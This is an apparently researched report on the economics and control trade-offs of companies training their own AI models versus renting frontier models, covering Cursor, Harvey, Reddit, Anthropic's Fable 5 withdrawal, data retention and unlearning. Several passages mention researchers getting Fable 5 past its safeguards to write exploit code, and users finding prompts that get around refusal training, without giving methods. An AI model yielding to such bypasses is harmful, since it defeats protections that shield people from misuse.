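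Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, on the same Kimi model. *Model Drop* reports that Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks. On a newer version of CursorBench, it scored 63.2, between Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest effort setting (64.8) and GPT-5.5 at its default (59.2). On Terminal-Bench 2.0, it tied with Opus 4.7 at about 69, behind GPT-5.5 at 82.7. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* summarises measurements by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, which ranked it third among coding agents overall and second for both cost and time per task.

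The standard price did not change, but Artificial Analysis (2026) notes that Cursor defaults to a faster version, which costs $3 for input and $15 for output. That is slightly more than GPT-5.4 cost in March. A programmer who keeps the default therefore pays mostly for speed and saves much less.

Composer 2.5 was also a much bigger project than its low price suggests. Cursor told Artificial Analysis that about 85% of the computing behind the model went into Cursor's own training, which is nearly six times what Moonshot used to train the base model. Few companies could justify training on that scale, but Cursor had annualised revenue of about $2.6 billion when SpaceX agreed to buy it for $60 billion, according to IDC's *SpaceX, Cursor, and the Race to Build the Best Coding LLM* (2026).

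Cursor has since moved towards training from scratch. In May it announced a much larger model with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, using ten times as much computing in total. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5, a general model trained alongside Cursor and aimed at coding and other agent work. According to NeuronFeed, it costs $2 for input and $6 for output, which makes it more expensive than standard Composer 2.5 but cheaper than the faster version.

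### Harvey's first model and its rising bills

Harvey has tried custom training twice. In 2024 it worked with OpenAI on a custom legal model, but general models soon caught up. In May 2025, Digital Watch's *Harvey adds Google and Anthropic AI* reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at legal drafting on Harvey's own benchmark, while OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet were better suited to complex pre-trial work. Harvey, quoted in *Fact checking using AI*, said seven models had overtaken its original system in less than a year. The "system" may have included more than the trained model, but Sacra's *Harvey at $75M ARR* (2025) concludes that the results pushed Harvey to give up on having its own legal model. Harvey switched to models from several developers.

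Renting those models became expensive in 2026. Sourcery's *$11B Harvey Hits $300M ARR & 13 Trillion Tokens* reports that Harvey's usage grew from 1 trillion tokens in January to an estimated 13 trillion in June. Harvey updated its agents in March. An agent that reads hundreds of documents and checks its own work uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

Harvey's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying the direct costs of a service, fell from about 50% at the start of the year to minus 50% by June, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026). For every $100 of revenue, Harvey's direct costs rose from about $50 to $150. Bloomberg attributed these figures to one unnamed person, and Harvey declined to comment on its finances.

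Sourcery's figures imply that Harvey was paying roughly $2.90 per million tokens, or less if its costs included anything besides models. Annual revenue of $300 million is $25 million a month, so a margin of minus 50% means costs of $37.5 million a month, spread over 13 trillion tokens. The resulting price is well below the list price of a frontier model, probably because agents reread the same documents many times and caching makes that cheaper.

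Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Increases Token Use 14X in Just 6 Months* (2026) discusses who will end up paying for AI. If AI costs keep rising, companies may do more legal work themselves to control them, or press law firms to absorb them, which would lead the firms to press suppliers such as Harvey.

### Whether Tenet rescued Harvey's margin

In August 2026, Harvey announced Tenet, a model it had built on Moonshot's newer Kimi K3. By September, Harvey's gross margin was positive again. Bloomberg's sources credited the recovery to both Tenet and other changes in how Harvey used AI. Constantin writes that Harvey "stopped renting", but Anthropic has told investors that Harvey still needs its Opus model for the hardest tasks.

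Harvey's announcement, *Tenet Research Preview*, describes initial research results and says the company is still adding computing capacity to bring the work into production. Unless Harvey put Tenet into wide use within weeks, most of the recovery must have come from something else, such as sending simpler tasks to cheaper models.

Other companies have cut their AI costs without training a model. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that AT&T cut its costs by 56% by moving work to open models, with a 2% fall in output quality. In September, speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* also credited cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with helping to control costs.

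Harvey trained Tenet with reinforcement learning on about 1,750 legal tasks. Each task gave the model a short request from an imaginary law-firm partner, a set of client files, and tools for searching, reading and drafting. A judge model then marked the work against an expert's list of about 50 criteria per task. The score also rewarded finding the underlying legal issues, included a bonus for meeting every criterion, and slightly favoured shorter work. Harvey used LoRA, a method common in light fine-tuning, but ran the training on about 150 processors for two months. The computing would have cost about $1.1 million at roughly $5 per processor-hour, the rate that Thomson's final run implies.

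Harvey trained Tenet without customer data, including law firms' private files. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, Tenet met every criterion in 19.7% of tasks, compared with 10.8% for Kimi K3, according to Fireworks AI, which provided the training service. On a 50-task test of contract work, Tenet scored 11.3% and Kimi K3 9.3%, a difference of only one task.

Fireworks AI also reports a rise from 58.8% to 74.0% on an outside test of corporate legal work, but more than half of that gain came from Harvey's software. Harvey notes in a technical appendix that the untrained Kimi K3 scored 67.5% in the same setup, so training accounts for only 6.5 of the 15.2 points.

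Tenet costs slightly more to run per task than its base model, $5.92 compared with $5.62. But training made more attempts succeed, which cut the cost of a fully correct result from about $52 to $30. The value of that saving depends on how lawyers use the drafts that aren't fully correct. A draft that misses one criterion out of 50 may need only a small correction, though somebody has to find the mistake first.

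Training had clearer benefits in narrower work. Harvey's Review Table lets a lawyer ask the same questions of up to 10,000 documents and see the answers in a grid. Harvey and a partner trained GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to fill in the cells. Harvey reports that the trained model beat the strongest alternatives by 3.6 points on answer quality and 12.1 points on citations, at roughly a tenth of the cost per cell. Thomson Reuters also uses its model mainly for bulk document review.

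In a second project, Harvey tested models on the due diligence that lawyers do before a company is sold. A single task can involve 80 million tokens of documents, and no existing system met more than 43.8% of the criteria. With new software that let a main model delegate parts of the job to other models, GLM-5.2 met 46.1%. Training GLM-5.2 to use the software raised its score to 60.1%, mainly because it had been delegating too little. The training contributed much more than the software did, although the model could not have learned to delegate without the software.

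Harvey's third project comes closest to Mistral's idea of putting institutional knowledge into a model. Harvey and a company called Engram gave a Qwen model with 27 billion weights about 100 million tokens of invented client files. The model explored the files, wrote a million tokens of organised notes, and trained on questions and other material it had generated from them. Afterwards it needed 58% fewer tokens to complete a task, because it had learned where to look. Harvey says it performed about as well as frontier models at a tenth of the cost per query.

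The model still searched the files, but training on them made it search better, a benefit that most of the retrieval experiments did not test. A law firm would also have to pay for this training and repeat it as new cases came in, so the method suits a large archive that many people search every day.

Training a model is a fixed cost, but Harvey still needs computing for every request, as the $5.92 per task shows. The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* is therefore only half right that owning a model "turns a variable cost into a fixed one".

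### Reddit and Amazon's Nova Forge

Cursor and Harvey started from open-weight models. Reddit used a closed model through Nova Forge, a service that Amazon launched on 2 December 2025, three months before Mistral's unrelated Forge. Nova Forge costs $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025).

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells access to checkpoints of Amazon's Nova models through Nova Forge. Checkpoints are copies of a model's weights saved at different points during its training. Customers can start from an early, middle or late checkpoint and mix their own text with Amazon's training data, according to *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* (AWS, 2025). They can then train the model further with reinforcement learning, using their own tasks and scores.

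Starting from an earlier checkpoint can help because, as Thomson Reuters found, a finished assistant has more abilities that further training can erode. With Amazon's Nova Forge, a customer can add its documents while the model is still learning from general text, then teach it to follow instructions. Amazon's training data helps limit how much the model forgets. Companies that download an open-weight model rarely get the developer's training data, so they have to assemble a substitute.

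Reddit wanted one model to replace several that each detected a different kind of harmful content. In *Amazon’s bet that AI benchmarks don’t matter*, Chris Slowe, Reddit's chief technology officer, gives the example of "Don't be a jerk", a rule that many Reddit communities share. He argues that a model trained on Reddit would have a good idea of what a jerk is. Most Reddit posts are public, so a general model's training data probably includes many of them, but it is less likely to include records of which posts moderators removed and why.

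Rosa Català of Reddit reported the results in an Amazon presentation of the service. Precision, the share of flagged posts that actually break a rule, rose by 26 percentage points, and the number of missed threats fell by 25%. If 60 of every 100 flagged posts had been real violations before, for example, 86 would be now. Amazon's summary does not give the starting values or compare the results with those of a frontier model, or a lightly trained one, on the same posts.

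That last comparison matters because light training is so cheap. *Customizing text content moderation with Amazon Nova* describes fine-tuning a Nova model for moderation with 10,000 examples in about an hour, for $55. Reddit may have needed more training than this to understand thousands of communities, but its published results don't show how much more. The sceptical *Is Nova Forge worth it?* makes a similar point about writing practice questions. Its author, who had not bought the service, got Nova Lite to use the right format every time by putting a few examples in the prompt. Getting the format right is much easier than judging whether a comment is abusive.

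Slowe's stated reasons for using Nova Forge were more about control than cost. He wanted to avoid surprises when a supplier changed its model, keep sensitive data away from outside developers, and own the weights. The extent of that ownership is unclear. AWS says a custom model stays in the customer's own cloud account, but Info-Tech Research Group notes that Amazon's documentation describes no way to export the weights. If they can't be exported, the customer can run its private model only on Amazon's cloud, whereas Cursor and Harvey can move theirs to any provider with suitable computers.

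Amazon is therefore a closed developer that lets customers do deep training, but Nova was not one of the top-ranked models when Reddit chose it. Amazon's current service also covers another of its models, Ergo, and several open-weight ones, but it advertises early checkpoints only for Nova. In one case Amazon describes, an open Qwen model with 14 billion weights, trained on 86,000 examples, beat two Claude models at analysing the energy market. Access to a closed developer's checkpoints may add little for such a narrow job.

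### How many tokens would pay for training

The number of tokens a company must process before training pays for itself depends on how much it saves per token. Suppose, for illustration, that a custom model saves $5 per million tokens compared with renting one. A $40 million project like Thomson Reuters' would then pay for itself after 8 trillion tokens. A single training run at $450,000, the cost of Thomson Reuters' final one, would need 90 billion.

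These totals assume that the price of renting stays the same. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. An MIT study cited in *How much does it cost to think?* (2026) found a fall of five to ten times a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) lists earlier estimates from about threefold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

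If the saving starts at $s$ and shrinks smoothly by a factor of $f$ over a year, the average saving in that year is

$$\bar{s} = s\,\frac{1-1/f}{\ln f}$$

If the price starts at $5 and falls 13-fold, it averages $1.80. The table shows how many tokens a company would have to process within a year to recover its money. The last row adds $4 million for upkeep, enough for ten people at $400,000 each, the figure assumed earlier for Thomson Reuters' team.

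| Assumption | $40 million project | $450,000 training run |
|---|---|---|
| Saving stays at $5 | 8 trillion | 90 billion |
| Saving falls fivefold | 16 trillion | 180 billion |
| Saving falls 13-fold | 22 trillion | 250 billion |
| Saving falls 13-fold, plus upkeep | 24 trillion | 2.5 trillion |

Upkeep barely changes the requirement for the large project but raises it tenfold for the small one. The total cost of a cheap training run stays low only if the company already employs people who can test the model, fix it and train the next one.

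Waiting longer than a year hardly helps. If the saving per token falls 13-fold each year, a company that processes the same amount every year makes 92% of its total savings in the first year. A company that uses 10 billion tokens a month would recover $450,000 in nine months if it kept saving $5 per million tokens. If the saving started at $5 and fell 13-fold a year, the company would recover only about $234,000, however long it kept the model.

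Harvey, by contrast, would process 156 trillion tokens a year at June's rate. The hypothetical saving of $5 per million tokens is too high for Harvey, which seems to have paid less than $3 per million in total. But even a saving that started at $1 per million tokens and fell 13-fold over the year would total about $56 million, more than enough to cover a $40 million project and its upkeep. Harvey's usage has also grown faster than prices have fallen, which can keep the total saving high even as the saving per token shrinks.

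The 13-fold figure probably overstates how quickly some companies would lose the savings from a custom model. It measures the cost of a fixed level of performance, while a company whose customers demand the newest frontier model keeps paying frontier prices. Running a custom model also gets cheaper as hardware and software improve. The custom model can still become more expensive than renting. If renting costs $6 per million tokens and running the custom model costs $1, a 13-fold fall in the rental price over a year would make renting cheaper after about eight months, assuming the cost of running the custom model does not change.

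The calculation also favours training by attributing the whole saving to it. A company that moves from Claude to an open-weight model saves money even without training, as AT&T did. The saving is due to training only on work that the untrained model does too badly to be useful. That may be a large share of Cursor's work, since Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 on Cursor's tasks before training. At AT&T, quality fell by only 2%, so training had much less left to improve.

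## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models: who controls the model

A company might train its own model even if renting were cheaper, because the developer of a rented model can withdraw it, change it or impose new terms. Mistral sells Forge partly on this argument. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for almost three weeks.

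### The order and the reasons for it

Anthropic had released both models on 9 June. They share the same weights. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale, while only a few trusted partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive cybersecurity. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026), the government ordered Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June to cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including American companies.

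The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic says that several weaker models could do the same. American Banker's *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order* quotes an account less flattering to Anthropic from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. He said the government first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic's chief executive refused. Whichever account is right, customers had no part in the dispute and could do nothing to keep the model running.

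Companies still don't know when this might happen again. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, points out that the administration has not published its framework for advanced models, so outsiders don't know which ones it covers. Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. That piece argues that the government now decides in practice when developers may release their best models, although Trump's executive order of 2 June ruled out mandatory licensing. Despite the think tank's stance, OpenAI's conduct supports the argument. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. News came on 8 July that the government had approved a wider launch.

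### What customers lost

On 12 June, GitHub suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, which offers models from many developers. In the notice announcing the suspension, GitHub (2026) told customers that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, were still available. A product that could run on Opus 4.8 could therefore keep working, perhaps with worse results on the hardest tasks.

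The British MP Alistair Carns wrote that British companies had been testing the model and British hospitals piloting it, according to the trade publication CXM (2026). An AI consultant quoted by American Banker said that customers "in the middle of builds got cut off". According to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026), roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders demanded that the government reverse the ban. They argued that the ban took a tool away from defenders while GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, filled the gap.

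None of these accounts includes an estimate of the damage. It was probably modest for most companies, because Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too little time for many of them to build anything important on it. A similar order against a model in use for a year would do far more harm. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out how deeply they had built such models into their tools and how they would keep operating without them.

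At a Paris trade fair in June, executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision said their companies already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one supplier. This account comes from *美国对人工智能的限制促使欧洲企业分散风险* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, so it needs some caution.

In *Anthropic Fable 5 的72小时后禁封，彻底引爆了开源AI？* (李, 2026), Yash Patel draws a stronger lesson from the episode, that companies should own their models. But Patel runs Applied Compute, which builds custom AI for businesses. He adds that companies do not want to be locked in to one supplier. They can avoid that by using several suppliers, without training a model of their own.

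### The dispute over keeping customers' data

Companies had started to object to Fable 5 before the government intervened. When Anthropic released the model, it began keeping all prompts and answers for at least 30 days, even when customers used the model through another company's cloud. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warns that this overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft stopped letting its own staff choose Fable 5 because the rule conflicted with its internal standard, but kept offering it to customers. Amazon's cloud, AWS, blocks a request if the model requires retention and the customer's account forbids it.

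Anthropic's reason was that serious misuse can be spread over many sessions and accounts. A single request may look harmless, and software can detect the pattern only by comparing that request with earlier ones. Anthropic says it does not train on business customers' data without permission.

This did not reassure everyone. A consultant who works closely with Anthropic told Fortune that many companies had an "almost allergic reaction" to the rule (Forlini 2026, *As OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies hand over knowledge as well as money when they use AI. Microsoft sells cloud services to companies that want to run their own models, so Nadella has a business interest in raising this concern.

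OpenAI used the opportunity to compete by promising, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), to keep deleting eligible customers' prompts and answers after processing them. It also previewed a system for detecting patterns of misuse in text that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI would learn only the type and severity of a problem.

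Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that Anthropic designed with more than 100 organisations, in which monitoring data can stay in the customer's cloud account. Automated checks send warnings to the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the text. Most of the large US banks took part in the discussions, which suggests that even companies with strict data rules would rather negotiate than give up the best models.

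The new system is not yet available to everyone. In November 2026, Anthropic's page on *Covered Models* still listed 30-day retention as the default for every Fable and Mythos model. Eligible customers are temporarily exempt, but Anthropic can change or withdraw the exemption. For customers who use the models through Copilot, it lasts only until the end of the year, according to GitHub's announcement of Fable 5.1 (2026).

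These arrangements govern what a developer keeps, but the prompt still has to reach the developer's computers or a cloud company's. Companies that cannot allow this, such as the hedge funds with secret trading languages, have to run a model themselves.

### Updates that break products

A rented model can also change while customers are using it. Such a change broke the products of the companies Salamanca described. Fable 5 changed without getting a new version number. To satisfy the government, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the method from Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. When that happens, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. A company that had tested its coding tool on 10 June would have had to test it again in July.

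Weights on a company's own machines stay the same until the company replaces them. This helps a bank that must show a regulator how its system behaves, though the bank also goes without any improvements. Training a custom model doesn't remove the risk of updates, because each new version can also behave differently. Thomson Reuters' training, for example, apparently made its model more likely to accept an overruled precedent. A company that controls its own model can at least find such a fault before release and keep using the old version.

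### What training adds to control

The table compares four ways of using a model. The entries follow from where the weights are and who can change them.

| Arrangement | Can someone else switch it off? | Can someone else change it? | Does text leave the company's machines? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented frontier model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unmodified open-weight model on the company's machines | No, but a law could forbid its use | No | No |
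| Custom-trained open-weight model on the company's machines | No, but a law could forbid its use | No | No |
| Custom-trained model that only runs on a supplier's cloud | Yes | Depends on the contract | Yes |

The second and third rows are the same because the company is protected when it runs the model itself, and training the model adds no further protection. A custom model can even give a company less control than a free downloaded one. Reddit, for example, may be unable to move its moderation model off Amazon's cloud.

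A company that wants control of its model needs to train it mainly when the open-weight version isn't good enough for the job. Open-weight models may already be good enough for legal work, since the unmodified GLM-5.2 almost matched Claude Opus 4.8 on Thomson Reuters' tests. A law firm that wanted independence from Anthropic could have used GLM-5.2 with almost no loss in quality. Cursor's base model was far behind the frontier models on Cursor's own coding tasks, so Cursor had to train it to make it a reasonable substitute for a rented model.

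Training can also change a model's behaviour in ways that instructions may not. Thomson Reuters used it to replace the political values that Qwen had learned from Alibaba. This gives a company more control than just being able to keep the model running. But GLM-5.2 scored nearly as well on political neutrality without that training, so a company should try a few other models before training its own.

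Running a model takes work even if a company doesn't train it. Forlini notes that companies need more technical expertise to do it, and may get weaker results in areas such as coding and financial analysis. Rob Gregory, head of information security at the advisory firm Optiv, told her that companies are "trading control for responsibility". A cheaper safeguard is to rent the best model and keep an open-weight one ready as a substitute. The company would have to test the substitute on its real tasks beforehand. Its documents, search index and tests would work with either model, but knowledge trained into one model's weights would not transfer to the other.

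### Permissions

Training on internal documents can also take away some of the control a company already has. Suppose only twelve people in personnel may open the file of managers' salaries. With retrieval, the search software can check who is asking and skip the file for everyone else. The salaries then never enter the prompts for their questions, so a model that wasn't trained on them can't reveal them, however the question is worded. This works only if the company has set the permissions correctly, but an administrator can inspect and fix them.

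If the company trains a model on the file, every employee who uses the model gets the same weights, which don't record who may see which information. The company can train the model to refuse questions about salaries, but this only makes refusal likely, and people can find prompts that get around it. Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards the strongest it had ever applied, but Amazon's researchers found a way past one of them within days.

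A company could instead train a separate set of added weights for each restricted collection and load only the sets for collections the user is allowed to see. Ten collections allow $2^{10}$, or 1,024, combinations of permissions, too many to train a set for each, so the software has to combine sets as needed. Combining them can work badly, as the Amazon researchers who compared retrieval with training found when they averaged the added weights for several documents.

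Models designed for this from the start may do better. In *FlexOlmo* (2025), Shi, Bhagia and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI had different data owners train separate parts of a model on their own private text. The finished model can include or leave out each part when it answers, with no further training. A company could use this to switch off the part trained on personnel files, although it would need a separate part for each level of access.

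The simplest solution is to train only on material that every user may see, and to retrieve the rest. Harvey did something similar with Tenet, which it trained without any law firm's files. This approach suits training that teaches a way of working, but it is less suited to Mistral's broader idea of training on a company's records, because many of the most valuable records are confidential.

### Memorised text and deletion

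A model can memorise some text word for word, though it does not keep a copy of each document. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues measured this in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of doing so. An even chance of getting 50 tokens right in a row requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token, since $0.986^{50} \approx 0.5$. The models had memorised far less of most of the other books.

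Harry Potter is an extreme case, because copies and quotations of it are all over the internet. A model is much less likely to reproduce a contract word for word if it appears only once in the company's training text. But companies that want a model to learn their documents train it on many restatements of each one, using methods such as EntiGraph. The better this training works, the more of the company's information someone could extract from the model, even if in different words. The company would then have to guard the weights as carefully as the documents.

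Deletion is harder still. Suppose a client ends its contract with a law firm and asks the firm to delete the client's files. If the firm uses retrieval, it deletes the files and their index entries, then deals with any backups and logs. If it trained a model on the files, the only sure way to remove their influence is to go back to the weights from before that training and repeat all the training since then without the files. For a model like Thomson Reuters', that could mean repeating most of the final training run and then the tests.

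Researchers are looking for cheaper methods of unlearning, which means making a model forget information. Most methods train the model a little further so that it stops giving the unwanted information, while trying to preserve its other abilities. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that after unlearning with methods designed to preserve usefulness, models still had 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers compressed the models by storing each weight in only four bits, the figure rose to 83%.

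Compression can undo unlearning because it rounds the model's weights. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54. If the compressed model can store only tenths, both values become 0.5 and the change disappears. Unlearning methods that protect the model's other abilities tend to make small changes like this. This is a problem for a company that runs its own model, because compressing a large model is a common way to fit it onto fewer processors. A firm could test that a client's information was gone, then bring much of it back by compressing the model for everyday use.

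Correcting a fact has similar problems, since later training can bring back the old answer. A company with a legal duty to correct or delete personal data should therefore keep that data out of training.

### Chips and Chinese base models

A company that owns its model still depends on others for processors. Bloomberg, Mistral and Thomson Reuters all trained their models on Nvidia processors. The American government cannot switch off a processor in a company's own building as easily as it stopped Anthropic's service, but many companies rent processors from American cloud providers, which also have to obey its orders.

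Access to base models is a more immediate concern. Thomson Reuters, Cursor and Harvey all rely on Chinese developers to keep publishing weights and on governments to let them use those weights. In July 2026, the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, which left Anthropic as the only major AI developer that had not, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*. Anthropic then opposed blanket bans too, according to the headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Masnick questions how much Anthropic's opposition means and accuses the company of wanting to ban whatever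 makes open models good.

A company would keep any weights it had already downloaded, but a ban could make using them illegal or unacceptable to customers. Even a ban on only new models would hurt, because general models improve so quickly that a company unable to move to newer base models would soon fall behind companies that rent theirs.

Companies have some alternatives to Chinese models. Mistral publishes open-weight models in Europe, and Siemens uses Nvidia's Nemotron alongside DeepSeek and Qwen. Patience (2026) reports in *Patience on AI* that in October 2026 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open, an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta calls the most capable American open-weight model so far. A company that runs an unmodified Chinese model could switch to Meta's after testing it and adjusting its prompts. A company that has custom-trained a Chinese model could reuse its examples,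 tests and scoring, but would have to repeat the training.

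## Whether companies are leaving general-purpose models

Some commentary on Forge also claimed that universal chatbots are coming to an end. The claim has no clear author. It could mean that specialised models will replace general ones, that companies will use both, or that agents will take over work people now do by typing into a chat window. Usage data from 2026 give little support to the idea that specialised models are replacing general ones. The data do show companies mixing more models and giving more work to agents, but a company can do both without training a model.

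### The claim that general-purpose AI is over

The boldest claim by a named author that companies are leaving general-purpose models is in Koukoumidis's *The Era of General Purpose AI Is Over* (2026). He argues that the companies that build specialised models will win, because developers build frontier models to do reasonably well at everything, while every business has its own work. Koukoumidis is chief executive of Oumi, which sells tools for building custom models. Oumi launched its platform on the day he published the essay, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oumi aims to simplify and automate custom AI model development* (2026).

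In *The Case for Specialized Intelligence*, a second essay from the same day, Koukoumidis (2026) accepts that a general model is the right choice for an app like ChatGPT, whose users may ask about anything. His argument concerns narrow, predictable company work. For example, an insurer's claims department may ask a model the same 30 questions about every file, and it gains nothing from the model's ability to write songs. A smaller model that answers those questions well could cost much less to run.

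The argument is weaker on quality, because broad training also improves narrow work. GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on most public financial tests, and newer general models have since outperformed other finance models. Oumi's evidence is weak. PYMNTS repeats Oumi's claim that a general model can cost five to ten times as much to run as a specialised one. It also cites an Oumi case study, which says that a large US bank used Oumi's platform after a general system failed about half of the bank's code-translation tests. That figure means little without the custom model's score on the same tests.

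### What companies use and pay for

The most detailed data come from gateways, services that pass requests to many developers' models and can count the tokens. Vercel, OpenRouter and Databricks publish figures from gateways they sell, so all three benefit when customers use many models instead of buying directly from one developer.

Open-weight models handled under 10% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026, according to Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026). Heise online (2026) reported that the share had passed 70% by October. The table also includes June figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), July spending data from Vercel, and later figures from Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) and OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026).

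| Gateway | Period in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens (%) | Open-weight share of spending (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel | June | 29 | under 4 |
| Vercel | July | 36 | 8.6 |
| Vercel | August | 56 | 14 |
| Databricks | November | 30.9 | – |
| OpenRouter | Late November | 78 | just over 25 |

The Databricks share had been 7.3% in July. Databricks' gateway data come from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026), but this comparison covers only the models the company hosts itself.

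Companies on these gateways are moving work away from expensive closed models, but mostly to other general-purpose models. Databricks counts GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, GPT-OSS and Gemma as open-weight, and all are general-purpose model families. A company that replaces Claude with an unmodified GLM model has changed supplier but has not followed Mistral's advice.

Closed developers have not lost business overall either. Spending on OpenRouter was 8.4 times as high in late November as in early January, and closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of it. Even if they had accounted for all spending in January, spending on them would have grown about sixfold.

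Token shares also exaggerate how many companies have switched, because a few heavy users can raise them. In June, open-weight models handled 29% of Vercel's tokens, but only about one in eight of its enterprise customers ran one in production, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026).

Gateway customers are not typical either, since they have arranged to switch between models. A company that buys ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini subscriptions directly from the developer does not appear in the data. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, can see more of these purchases. Fortune (2026) reports that in July, 6.1% of Ramp's customers that buy AI paid for platforms that serve open-weight models, up from 4.5% in January, while Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated.

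The ranking of the large developers depends on the measure. According to Vercel, Anthropic received 61% of spending on Vercel's gateway in April, Google 21% and OpenAI 12%, but Google's models processed the most tokens. OpenAI's share would probably be larger in data that included ChatGPT subscriptions. Patience wrote in October that Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast, though more slowly than before.

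None of these figures shows how many companies fine-tune or train models. Ramp's 6.1% is a rough hint at best, because customers of those platforms can run either a custom model or an unmodified one. The gateway data probably omits many custom models, since a company such as Thomson Reuters can run its own model without sending requests through a gateway. Custom training could be growing quickly without showing up in this data.

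### The case for renting one model and owning another

*Rent the frontier model, own the one trained on your work* (Neely, 2026) summarises a more moderate argument that the investor Matt Turck made in November 2026. Companies first rented AI from what was effectively a duopoly of frontier developers. Their bills rose when they adopted agents, which use far more tokens than chat. Turck expects companies to keep renting frontier models for general abilities, but also to own smaller open-weight models post-trained on their own work. The smaller models would be faster, cheaper and better at that work.

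The training material would be agent traces, which are records of what an agent did on each job. If an agent handles a refund request, for example, the trace contains the customer's message, the order the agent looked up, the refund it proposed and the correction an employee made. Engineers can rebuild the order system as it stood that day, give another model the same message, and score whether it reaches the corrected result. Reinforcement learning can then train a model on thousands of such cases.

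The argument for training on traces is better than the general one about internal documents, because traces can capture unwritten ways of working. Traces also accumulate through ordinary use, so a company does not have to pay experts to invent every task.

Nadella of Microsoft calls such records "exhaust". Friedman's *Closed Source AI Models are not Trojan Horses* explains how Nadella builds on a paradox from the economist Kenneth Arrow. A buyer cannot judge the value of information without seeing it, but once the buyer has seen it, they already have it. With AI, the buyer is the one who has to reveal information, because a model needs private context to give a useful answer. Friedman worries that a company may keep its documents but depend on somebody else's software to use them. He does not think the main danger is that developers secretly take the information.

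Turck has a financial interest in the argument. He is a managing director at the investment firm FirstMark, according to Product Hunt's *Matt Turck* profile. DoNews' *Remanence获3000万美元种子轮融资* (2026), an automatically generated brief, reports that FirstMark co-led a $30 million investment in Remanence, a start-up that trains open-weight models on agent traces. Tech.eu's *Synthesia and Datadog CEOs back AI startup Remanence in $30M funding round* (2026) confirms the amount.

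Other investors have made similar arguments. In a post announcing its investment in an AI company, a16z wrote that most organisations would benefit from being able to update a model's weights. The investment firm Sequoia is more cautious in its guide *Own Your Intelligence*, which shares a title with the newsletter essay on Forge. Sequoia sees more of its portfolio companies shaping their own weights, but it still considers rented frontier models right for many kinds of work.

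According to Neely's summary, Turck also concedes that training on traces takes good practice environments and people who have built them before, and that most of those people work at a handful of AI developers. The traces need care because they contain the agent's mistakes and may follow procedures that the company has since changed. A company would also have to check whether its contract lets it train a model on a rented model's output.

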